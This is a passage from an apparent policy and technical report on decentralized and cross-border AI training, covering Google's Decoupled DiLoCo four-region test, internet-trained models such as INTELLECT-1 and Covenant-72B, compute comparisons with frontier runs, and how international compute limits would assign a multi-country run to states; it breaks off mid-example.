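The technical report does not list the contributors' countries, although the public dashboard was designed to show where the nodes were. Pluralis rejected machines with a delay of more than 80 milliseconds, presumably for a round trip, so the accepted machines were at most 8,000 km of fiber from the point where Pluralis measured. Half of the machines had a delay of 28 milliseconds or less, which puts them within 2,800 km. Machines that close could be spread over several European countries or all be in the United States. Pluralis could estimate the countries from the internet addresses it logged when machines asked to join, as Prime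 Intellect could for INTELLECT-2.

Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* gives the locations for a much smaller run, which trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with 14 Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto. The Macs generated the answers, and a single B200 updated the weights. The run crossed borders in the same way as INTELLECT-2.

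## Google's 2026 test of Decoupled DiLoCo in four US regions

In April 2026, Google published a training run that linked its own sites over the kind of ordinary connections volunteers rely on. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by a team from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on chips in four regions of the United States. The connections between the regions carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, according to Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). That is not much more than INTELLECT-1 had.

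Gemini's pods wait for each other at every update, and the model copies in the original DiLoCo wait at every exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo removes that wait. Google designed it mainly to keep training going when hardware fails, and it inherits most of its bandwidth savings from Streaming DiLoCo.

### Learners and a syncer

The system divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner has a full copy of the model and runs its own conventional training job over fast local links. A separate program, the syncer, keeps the shared version of the model and runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) because they fail less often than AI chips.

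In Google's experiments, the model had 24 fragments of roughly equal size. The syncer updated one fragment per step, so each had its turn every 24 steps. One turn works as follows:

1. Each learner trains on its own data without pausing. After every step, it reports to the syncer how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, have reported. Google usually set the quorum to one.
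3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part.
4. It fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported and combines their changes into one update. Learners that are slow or broken do not count this time.
5. It applies the update to the shared fragment with the same kind of outer optimizer as in the original DiLoCo, and sends the result to all learners.
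6. Each learner overwrites its own copy of the fragment with the new one, about two steps after the syncer fetched it.

Overwriting discards any changes the learner made to that fragment during those two steps. Streaming DiLoCo mixed the local and shared versions instead, but the team found that overwriting worked best with many learners.

The extra wait in step 3 has to fit into the two steps that the exchange may take. The time to spare is

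slack = 2 × T(step) − (T(quorum) + T(sync))

If a training step takes 1 second, the quorum 0.2 seconds and the exchange 0.8 seconds, there is 1 second of slack. The syncer uses only part of it, to be safe.

Learners that run at different speeds contribute different amounts of work, so the syncer weights their changes by

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

The first factor rewards the amount of text a learner has processed. The second rewards large batches, which give more reliable gradients. Here is an example with three learners:

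| Learner | Steps | Tokens | Weight | Share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 24 | 24 million | 24 × 1 = 24 | 57% |
| Running at half speed | 12 | 12 million | 12 × 1 = 12 | 29% |
| Missing half of its chips | 24 | 12 million | 12 × 0.5 = 6 | 14% |

Averaging also shrinks the update, because the learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions. For example, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71. With eight learners, the average is only about 35% as long as each change, so the size of the update would depend on how many learners took part. The team therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. In the example, this gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. With 16 learners, this method raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

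### Rejoining after a failure

A learner that stops briefly can continue with its old weights, which the syncer replaces fragment by fragment over the next 24 steps. After a longer failure, the learner needs a new copy of the model. It connects to the syncer, records the time stamp on the first fragment it receives, and requests the weights and optimizer statistics from a healthy learner. The healthy learner sends them once it has received the same time stamp, and keeps training during the transfer. Meanwhile, the returning learner stores every fragment from the syncer. When the transfer ends, it applies the stored fragments in order to get up to date.

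The transfer to a returning learner may take at most 24 steps, or that learner would be further out of date than the others. It includes three numbers per parameter: the weight and two optimizer statistics. For a 12-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per number, that is 576 Gbit, which takes nearly five minutes at 2 Gbit/s. For the transfer to finish within 24 steps, each step would have to last at least 12 seconds, or about 5 seconds on a 5 Gbit/s connection. INTELLECT-1, by contrast, had to pause all its nodes during such a transfer.

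### The run in four regions

For the 12-billion-parameter model, the team used eight learners: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Each step took about as long as in a Decoupled DiLoCo run in a single data center. Exchanging a fragment took longer over the long-distance connections but fit within one training step, so the chips did not have to wait.

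Conventional data parallelism across the four regions was more than 10 to 20 times slower than Decoupled DiLoCo, a speed the team calls unusable. In the announcement, Douillard gives only the higher figure, more than 20 times.

The ratio depends heavily on the choice of connection. By Epoch AI's formula, one synchronization of a 12-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per number takes 192 seconds at 2 Gbit/s and 77 seconds at 5 Gbit/s, so any method that avoided most of this traffic would have been much faster. The team acknowledges that the comparison is "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large run would reserve enough bandwidth in advance. They also did not run Streaming DiLoCo over the same connections, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from removing the wait for slow learners and how much from exchanging less data.

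Google has not published the number of chips, the amount of training text, the duration or any benchmark scores for this run. If the model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, training took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 12 billion × 240 billion), less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for INTELLECT-1. Google does not say whether the traffic used the public internet or its own network. It says only that existing connections between data centers can usually provide this much bandwidth.

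The run is good evidence that a large developer can train one model across a country without building special network links. It was far smaller than a frontier run, and all the chips were in the United States. The method would probably work across borders, since the learners do not wait for each other and a few dozen milliseconds of extra delay would hardly matter. Google has not reported trying this.

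### What was simulated and what was measured

None of the three charts in the announcement shows results from the four-region run. According to the caption, the first two are based on simulations.

| Result | Decoupled DiLoCo | Conventional training | Type of result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed | 0.84 Gbit/s | 198 Gbit/s | simulated | 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centers |
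| Goodput under frequent failures | 88% | 27% | simulated | 1.2 million hypothetical chips |
| Average benchmark score | 64.1% | 64.4% | measured | trained 5-billion-parameter models |
| Speed across four regions | more than 10 to 20 times faster | – | measured | the 12-billion-parameter run |

The bandwidth figures are what each method needs to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, if each step takes one second. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbit/s when it sends 16 bits per number and 0.84 Gbit/s when it sends 4. Compressing to 4 bits raised the error of a 2-billion-parameter model by 0.09%, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

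The required bandwidth grows with model size and falls when steps take longer. For 12 billion parameters, the 4-bit figure is about 2 Gbit/s, which agrees with the connections in the real run. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, like Llama 4 Behemoth, it would be about 340 Gbit/s with one-second steps. A frontier run would therefore need much faster connections than the test used, although large companies already have them.

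For the goodput figures, the team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. The 27% in the chart is for data parallelism that stops whenever a chip fails. Google had already replaced that approach for Gemini 2.5 with "elastic" training, which continues without the failed slice. The fairer comparison is with the second row of this table:

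| Simulated goodput | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism that stops at each failure | 72% | 57% | 27% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 93% |

At 1.2 million chips, the elastic run would take about 50% longer than Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners to do the same work, and the run that stops at each failure would take more than three times as long. The failure rate is also an assumption, which the team calls aggressive. If chips failed once every five years, 1.2 million of them would have failures about as often as 240,000 do in the simulation. Judging by the simulated results for 150,000 and 300,000 chips, Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage over elastic training would then shrink from 30 percentage points to between 10 and 16.

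### The scores of trained models

The benchmark scores come from 5-billion-parameter models, based on Google's Gemma 4 design, that the team trained on 1 trillion tokens of text and images. They used about a thousand real chips and a simulated schedule of failures. Whenever a simulated chip failed, they left out its share of the batch.

In the chart, data parallelism averages 64.4% and Decoupled DiLoCo 64.1%. The published scores on seven text tests and seven image tests also average 64.4% for data parallelism without failures, and for Decoupled DiLoCo they average 64.3% without failures and 64.2% with them. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs on individual tests, so they are not evidence of a loss of quality.

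The results were more mixed after post-training. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, against 21.4% for the model trained with data parallelism. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4% against 23.8%. The team considers the models comparable overall. The gaps are large and go in both directions, so these tests could not detect a small effect of the training method.

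### Mixing chips and borrowing them

Because learners do not have to keep pace, they can use different chips. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four learners on TPUv5p chips and four on another generation, which is TPUv6e in the announcement and a table caption but TPUv5e in the paper's text. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation.

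| Rule for the syncer | Goodput | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Continue after one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Continue after one, with the extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the extra wait, the syncer often merged work from only one learner, and the model did much worse on the image tests. Adding the wait brought quality level with the synchronous version, with no chips idle. The model was small and trained on only 26 billion tokens, but the result matters for multi-site runs because, as Douillard points out, new chips do not arrive everywhere at once.

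Learners can also join a run for a few hours when chips are free. The team simulated a day-night cycle with four permanent learners and up to 12 temporary ones, which were available for half of the computation. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the time the four permanent learners would have needed alone, close to the ideal of 62.5% (0.5 + 0.5 / 4), while data parallelism took 80%. Test scores hardly changed.

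### What Google has said since

Douillard describes the system as practical for "production-level" pre-training, but as one of several approaches that Google is exploring. Google has not said that it used Decoupled DiLoCo for any released Gemini model. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, lists the Pathways software, but Google used Pathways for both the four-region test and its synchronous runs, so the listing does not show which method trained Argon. Argon's knowledge extends to March 2026, so Google was probably still training it when the team was finishing its paper, and the timing does not rule out Decoupled DiLoCo.

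Google is also investing in faster networks. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google intends its Virgo network to make a whole campus work as one system. A developer could combine synchronous training inside each campus with Decoupled DiLoCo between campuses.

### Tests by others

Jaghouar and colleagues replicated the original DiLoCo within eight months, but no one is known to have replicated Decoupled DiLoCo as a whole. An outside programmer has published code for the method, documented on a page also titled *Decoupled DiLoCo*, but working code does not confirm Google's results at scale.

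Other researchers have tested related methods or single parts of the system, with less favorable results. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tried a variant of DiLoCo on nanochat, a small open-source project for building a chatbot. Google's team notes that this variant did worse than data parallelism even in pre-training, contrary to Google's own findings. The team concludes that developers have to match data parallelism in pre-training, because later training does not close the gap.

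Shah and Sun (2026), in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, tested the outer optimizer that Google kept from the original DiLoCo. They deliberately delayed updates and found that training failed when the delay reached eight rounds or more. With an eight-round delay, a 1-billion-parameter model ended with a loss of 241, compared with about 10.8 for random guessing. Their own optimizer, which gives old updates less weight, kept the loss below the random-guessing level.

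These delays are much longer than those in Google's system, where a returning learner may be at most one round of 24 steps out of date. Shah and Sun's models were also barely trained, with a loss of about 7.5 even for their own method without any delay. The experiment therefore points to a possible weakness if delays grow, but does not show an error in Google's results. Shah and Sun also write that Google reported healthy training on a cluster of 2.4 million chips, but Google only simulated those chips.

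*HeLoCo* (2026) describes how a late update from one learner can push parts of the model in the wrong direction when learners differ in speed and train on different kinds of data. Google's tests do not cover this problem, since its team gives no indication that the learners had different kinds of data. Learners in a run across several countries might train on different kinds of data, for example if a law required some of it to stay where it was collected.

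## How large and how cross-border documented runs have become

Total FLOP allows a comparison between Google's Gemini Ultra and a model that strangers trained over the internet. Where a developer has published the numbers of parameters and tokens, the rule of thumb from the beginning gives the total:

total FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

| Run | Calculation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² |
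| Pluralis-8B | 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B | 6 × 40 billion × 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |

The result for INTELLECT-1 agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters used for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth uses 288 billion of its 2 trillion parameters per token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models.

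The chips may perform more operations than the formula counts. Pluralis's workers performed about 3.4 × 10²² because they repeated every forward pass. The formula also leaves out failed attempts, preliminary experiments and post-training. Its result depends on the token count as well. Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs of 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twice what the formula gives for Consilience with the 1.2 trillion tokens that Lidin and colleagues report.

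### The cases side by side

The table lists the runs by total FLOP, followed by those with no known total. The last column shows how strong the evidence about the sites is, and a dash marks a figure that is not publicly known. The distances for OpenDiLoCo and Miahi's run are straight-line distances between approximate locations.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Countries confirmed | Greatest known distance | Total FLOP | Evidence on sites |
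|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | – | – | none | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) | – | several data centers | none | – | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ | technical report |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | – | several clusters | none | – | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | developer's statement |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, 2025) | 2 trillion | several buildings | none | under 17 km | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | technical report |
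| Gemini Ultra (Google, December 2023) | – | several data centers | none | – | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | technical report |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 peers per round | none | – | 4.8 × 10²³ | technical report |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | – | none | – | 2.9 × 10²³ | developer's statement |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, November 2024) | 10 billion | up to 8 data centers | 5, unnamed | between continents | 6.0 × 10²² | technical report |
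| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect, May 2025) | 32 billion | one cluster and scattered machines | none | – | about 4 × 10²² at most | technical report |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed nodes | none | – | 2.6 × 10²² | technical report |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test (Google, April 2026) | 12 billion | 4 regions | 1 | – | about 1.7 × 10²² | technical report |
| OpenDiLoCo (Prime Intellect, July 2024) | 1.1 billion | 4 servers | 3 | about 8,000 km | under 1.2 × 10²² | technical report |
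| Miahi's run on 14 Macs | 8.3 billion | 4 cities and a GPU | 4 | about 6,500 km | – | developer's statement |
| NVIDIA's test (2025) | 340 billion | 2 data centers | 1 | about 1,000 km | – | developer's statement |
| Test by Dai and colleagues (2025) | – | 3 regions | none | 120 km | – | technical report |

Two totals near the bottom are upper limits. The OpenDiLoCo run used 32 H100s for about 4.4 days. At a full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they could have done at most 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. All the INTELLECT-2 experiments took place within two weeks, enough time for about 960 rounds of 21 minutes. If each of the 4,096 answers per round had 10,000 tokens, training on the resulting 39 billion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generating the answers took 4.5 times as much, for a total of about 4 × 10²² FLOP, excluding the training of the starting model, QwQ-32B.

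### How far the estimates can be off

Google and OpenAI have not published parameter or token counts for their large models, so the figures in the top rows are outside estimates. For many models without published details, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that a new model's score implies. The estimate is the median over all available benchmarks.

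Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute is known and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimated Gemini Ultra's compute at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by combining this method with what is known about Google's hardware, and labels that estimate "low-precision".

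GPT-4.5 has the same label, and a second approach gives a noticeably higher figure. When Epoch AI estimated what the run cost, it relied on the size of the cluster and the length of the run because it had better evidence for those than for the total FLOP. Its range is 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30% of peak speed, that makes

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 90 days = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

at the low end and 4 × 10²⁶ at the high end. Even the low figure is about 1.5 times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ in the list. Taking both low values together, or both high ones, exaggerates the spread, but the run could plausibly have been several times larger than the listed figure.

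Epoch AI assumed the tenfold range for Gemini 2.5. Its list of large models has no compute estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because benchmark scores are a poor guide to the compute of models that reason at length before answering.

The figure for Grok 3, an earlier xAI model, is 4.6 × 10²⁶. It is labeled "high-precision" because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, have said more about the hardware and training time. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known run.

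### Were the largest runs spread over several sites?

Some of the largest training runs have used more than one data center. Google trained two generations of Gemini in several data centers, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* counts Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 among the models known to have used multiple clusters. There is no evidence that the very largest run was multi-site, so it would be wrong to say that the largest runs in general are.

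xAI could have trained Grok 4 in one place. By Epoch AI's figures, its Colossus 1 site in Memphis had the computing power of 200,000 H100s in February 2025. At 30% of peak speed, a site of that size performs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days. This does not establish where Grok 4 was trained, but it removes the main reason to assume that xAI needed a second site.

It is also uncertain whether GPT-4.5 was trained on more than one campus. Epoch AI based its estimate of the cluster partly on satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. According to Epoch's data center table, Goodyear had about 58,000 H100 equivalents in January 2025, a month before the model's release. The "multicluster" run that OpenAI's engineers described could have taken place entirely at Goodyear if it needed no more than that, but if it needed 100,000, some of the chips were probably elsewhere.

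None of the developers in the top five rows has confirmed that its run crossed a border, and what is known about their hardware makes a cross-border run seem unlikely. For example, all 17 sites that Epoch AI's data center table lists under Google's name are in the United States. But the table does not cover every data center, and Google also owns smaller ones in Europe and Asia.

### A gap of about a thousand

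Three runs are confirmed to have crossed a border: OpenDiLoCo, INTELLECT-1 and Miahi's run, which only qualifies if writing answers counts as training.

INTELLECT-1 is the largest of the three runs whose total training compute is known. When INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024, Gemini Ultra had the highest total among the released models in Epoch AI's list, about 830 times that of INTELLECT-1. Three months later, Grok 3 had a total nearly 8,000 times that of INTELLECT-1. The table below compares the internet runs with Gemini Ultra and Grok 4.

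| Internet run | Times smaller than Gemini Ultra | Times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 105 | 1,050 |
| Consilience 40B | 170 | 1,700 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 830 | 8,300 |
| Pluralis-8B | 1,900 | 19,000 |

The confirmed cross-border runs have therefore been roughly a thousand times smaller than the frontier, or more. Errors in the estimates would not change this much, since the estimate for Grok 4 would have to be eight times too high for INTELLECT-1 to come within a factor of a thousand. Covenant-72B, which had at least 70 anonymous participants and probably crossed borders, could narrow the gap, but it was still about a thousand times smaller than a model released eight months earlier.

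By 2026 the real gap was probably wider than these ratios. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models was growing fivefold a year. If the frontier grew at that rate after Grok 4, it had reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the time Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026, or 3,000 times that model's training compute.

### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the compute of the largest projects training over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs had recently grown five-fold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink four-fold a year and internet runs would catch up around mid-2031.

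The time needed to close a gap is

years = ln(gap) / ln(20 / 5)

which gives 5.0 years for a gap of 1,000, and 5.5 years for a gap of about 2,000. Starting from a gap of 1,000 at the end of 2025, the two trends would develop as follows:

| End of year | Internet runs, growing 20× a year | Frontier runs, growing 5× a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 |
| 2026 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 250 |
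| 2027 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 63 |
| 2028 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 16 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 4 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 1 |

The table's last rows are hard to believe for either kind of run. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, so a run of the size projected for 2030 would need about 30 times that computing power or a much longer schedule. Frontier runs have grown partly because their duration has increased 1.4-fold a year, a trend that would make them last a full year around 2029. If their duration stopped increasing now, frontier compute would grow only about 3.6-fold a year, and by the same formula the gap would close in four years instead of five. The trends alone are therefore weak support for the view that internet runs will stay behind until the end of the decade.

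Epoch AI gives more weight to a different argument, about how much hardware such projects can gather. It does not expect bandwidth to be the obstacle. INTELLECT-1 sent 8 bits per number, and Epoch AI calculates that sending 4 bits for only a quarter of the numbers would allow a model eight times as large on the same connections. At the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, training that model would take 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with training would allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together these changes would raise the total from 6 × 10²² to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still about 30 times less than Grok 4, and Epoch AI expects other techniques to help close the gap.

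### Two ceilings

Epoch AI derives its limits on hardware from two earlier projects. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, is the largest volunteer computing project to date. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days. Bitcoin, whose participants are paid, has attracted about $30 billion worth of mining equipment and buildings. The same sum would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, capable of a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

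The two ceilings are 50 and 5,000 times the compute of the largest internet runs of 2025. At the historical growth rate of 20-fold a year, internet runs would reach the lower ceiling in 1.3 years, in the spring of 2027, and the higher one in 2.8 years, in late 2028. By then, frontier runs growing five-fold a year would be about 16 times larger than the higher ceiling. Epoch AI writes that the ceilings could allow the current growth of internet runs to last three to six years, but that would fit growth of about four-fold a year.

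Correcting the arithmetic makes Epoch AI's conclusion stronger. Another of its figures makes the internet networks look bigger than they are. It credits Covenant AI's network with an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 300 times less than a frontier data center. The numbers that Lidin and colleagues published later imply much less. An average round covered 199 million tokens in about 21 minutes, or 157,000 tokens per second, so the useful throughput was

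157,000 × 6 × 72 billion = 6.8 × 10¹⁶

operations per second. That is about 4,400 times less than the data center. Epoch AI's number is close to the theoretical peak speed of 180 B200 chips, so it may have counted what the machines could do at best. Its statement that networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold before reaching the ceilings also fits the lower figure better.

The ceilings rest on imperfect comparisons. Bitcoin miners buy machines to earn coins they can sell, and those machines cannot train a language model, so the comparison shows how much money a decentralized network can attract when the reward is large enough. Covenant AI also pays contributors through a blockchain, but whoever pays for the computing will eventually want income from the model, and a project that gives the weights away has to find that income elsewhere. The Folding@home limit may be too low, because it is based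 on a past peak and volunteers' hardware keeps improving.

The world has enough AI chips for runs much larger than Covenant-72B, which used an average of about 135 B200s if each peer contributed the expected eight. At the end of 2025, the world had about 15.7 million H100 equivalents of AI computing power, and Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71%. Everyone else held about 4.6 million H100 equivalents, roughly 15 times the capacity of the largest data center of the time, though most of these chips presumably had paying users already.

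### The trend and the runs of 2026

Runs since INTELLECT-1 have grown more slowly than 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B appeared about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 finished and was eight times larger, a growth rate of 4.7-fold a year. At 20-fold a year, the record in March 2026 would have been about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the size of Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June 2026, was smaller than INTELLECT-1.

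The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. From OpenDiLoCo in July 2024 to Covenant-72B, growth was at least nine-fold a year, because the jump from OpenDiLoCo to INTELLECT-1 took only four months. The 600,000-fold increase since 2020 also began with tiny experiments, and rapid growth is easier from a small base. That increase works out to 14-fold a year over exactly five years, or 20-fold a year over about four and a half.

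Among the runs in the table, internet training has recently grown about as fast as frontier training, so the gap between them has stayed roughly the same. This agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion that internet runs will not catch up this decade, but it casts doubt on the 20-fold growth rate used in part of its analysis. There are so few runs that one large project could restore the old trend, and such a project may have taken place unnoticed in 2026.

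### What is unknown and what did not happen

Public information is thinnest for the largest and smallest runs. At the top, Epoch AI can name only the largest run it is able to estimate. Grok 4 was more than a year old when it last held that position, and newer models may well have used more compute. Newer models don't always use more, however. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was concentrating on post-training. It expected OpenAI's next flagship to take more.

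Epoch AI warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times higher than it projects. The runs trained over the internet are about that size, so a cross-border run among them could be public but missing from the usual databases. A cross-border frontier run could be missing because its developer never mentioned it. Estimates for the models Epoch AI does record are also imprecise. Its database labels an estimate "confident" if it is within a factor of three, "likely" within ten and "speculative" within 30.

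For some runs there is positive evidence about borders, and for others there is only silence:

| Did the run cross a border? | Runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | OpenDiLoCo, INTELLECT-1, Miahi's run | the developers gave the countries or their number |
| No | NVIDIA's test, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test, INTELLECT-3 | named locations in one country, or a single cluster |
| Almost certainly not | Llama 4 | buildings at most 17 km of fiber apart |
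| Unknown, probably yes | INTELLECT-2, Covenant-72B | many scattered or anonymous contributors |
| Unknown | Consilience 40B, Pluralis-8B | no published list of locations |
| Unknown, probably not | Gemini Ultra, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 | the developers' largest known sites are in the United States |

A lack of public information is easiest to mistake for evidence in the last row. The indirect signs are also ambiguous. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. The contracts show that Microsoft wants its sites connected, but not which of them have trained a model together.

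Stargate UAE can be ruled out as an OpenAI training site only until it opens, which Epoch AI expects in December 2026. It should then have more computing power than Colossus 1 had five months before Grok 4 came out.

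## Assigning a multi-country training run to a state

States could limit the compute used to train any one model, or the total compute used for training in each state per year. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, a state could host twenty runs of 0.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, but with a yearly limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole state, it could host only two.

To enforce a run limit, inspectors have to add up the FLOP from all the sites and identify a government that is responsible for the run. To enforce a state limit, they also have to decide how much of the run to count toward each state's limit. The same run can be legal or a breach depending on how they divide it among the states.

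Published proposals mostly concern single runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals for AI agreements, only four of which include numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and Aguirre, in separate proposals, would ban it above 10²⁷ FLOP and also cap processing speed. The comparison has no category for a state's total compute, so the rules for dividing a run among national budgets are largely hypothetical.

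### A draft agreement with a limit on each run

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest ban threshold of the four in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement, but Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will for it did not exist.

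| Threshold | FLOP per run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10²² | the state reports the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Strict, post-training | 10²³ | ban on further training of an existing model |
| Strict | 10²⁴ | ban on any training run |

The draft contains no total for each state. The closest provision lets its governing council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips.

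Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, wherever it takes place. The FLOP from sites in different countries therefore count together, so dividing a run among four states doesn't bring it below a threshold.

The draft also requires any cluster with more than 16 H100 equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Training runs over the internet have much slower links, but they fit the last description. The Pluralis-8B network totaled about 40 H100 equivalents, so it would count as a covered cluster even though many contributors supplied only one consumer graphics card.

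A third provision restricts research on distributed training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Officials could apply it to some of the work on DiLoCo and its successors.

The draft is less clear about which state is responsible for a cross-border run. Each state promises not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the thresholds, but Scher and colleagues don't define jurisdiction. Elsewhere they write of a state's "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests jurisdiction extends beyond its territory. They also require inspectors to be present at "the training facility", in the singular, although INTELLECT-1 used up to eight data centers.

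For banned research, they consider the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop the part that happens under its authority. The article on training has no equivalent passage, but the same approach would make each participating state responsible for preventing its own part of the run.

### Which documented runs the draft would cover

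INTELLECT-1 is the only confirmed cross-border run that clearly exceeds the Monitored Threshold, at 6 × 10²² FLOP. Prime Intellect would have needed approval for it and could have used only techniques on an official list, which might not include DiLoCo.

OpenDiLoCo used at most 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which assumes its chips ran at full speed. If they ran at 41% of peak, as INTELLECT-1's nodes did within the United States, it would have used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the Monitored Threshold. Its 32 H100s would still have formed a covered cluster. Miahi has not published the compute of his run, but his 14 Macs and one B200 would need weeks at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP.

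Covenant-72B's training run probably crossed borders too. It used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under half the level at which the draft bans training. The frontier runs are far above that level. Gemini Ultra, for example, used about 50 times that level, so the draft would forbid such a run whether or not it crossed a border.

### Four ways to charge a run

If states had total budgets instead, they could choose among at least four rules:

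- The location rule charges each state for the computation done by chips on its territory.
- The developer rule charges the whole run to the home state of the company that trains the model.
- The owner rule charges each state for the computation done on chips that its companies own.
- The whole-run rule charges the full run to every state that hosts some of the chips.

The first three have a basis in international law, which *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains for data centers. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle gives it authority over its citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Several governments can therefore claim authority over the same data center, but a government with a valid claim may not be able to enforce it.

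Suppose that a developer based in state A uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model in four states, with a quarter of the work in each:

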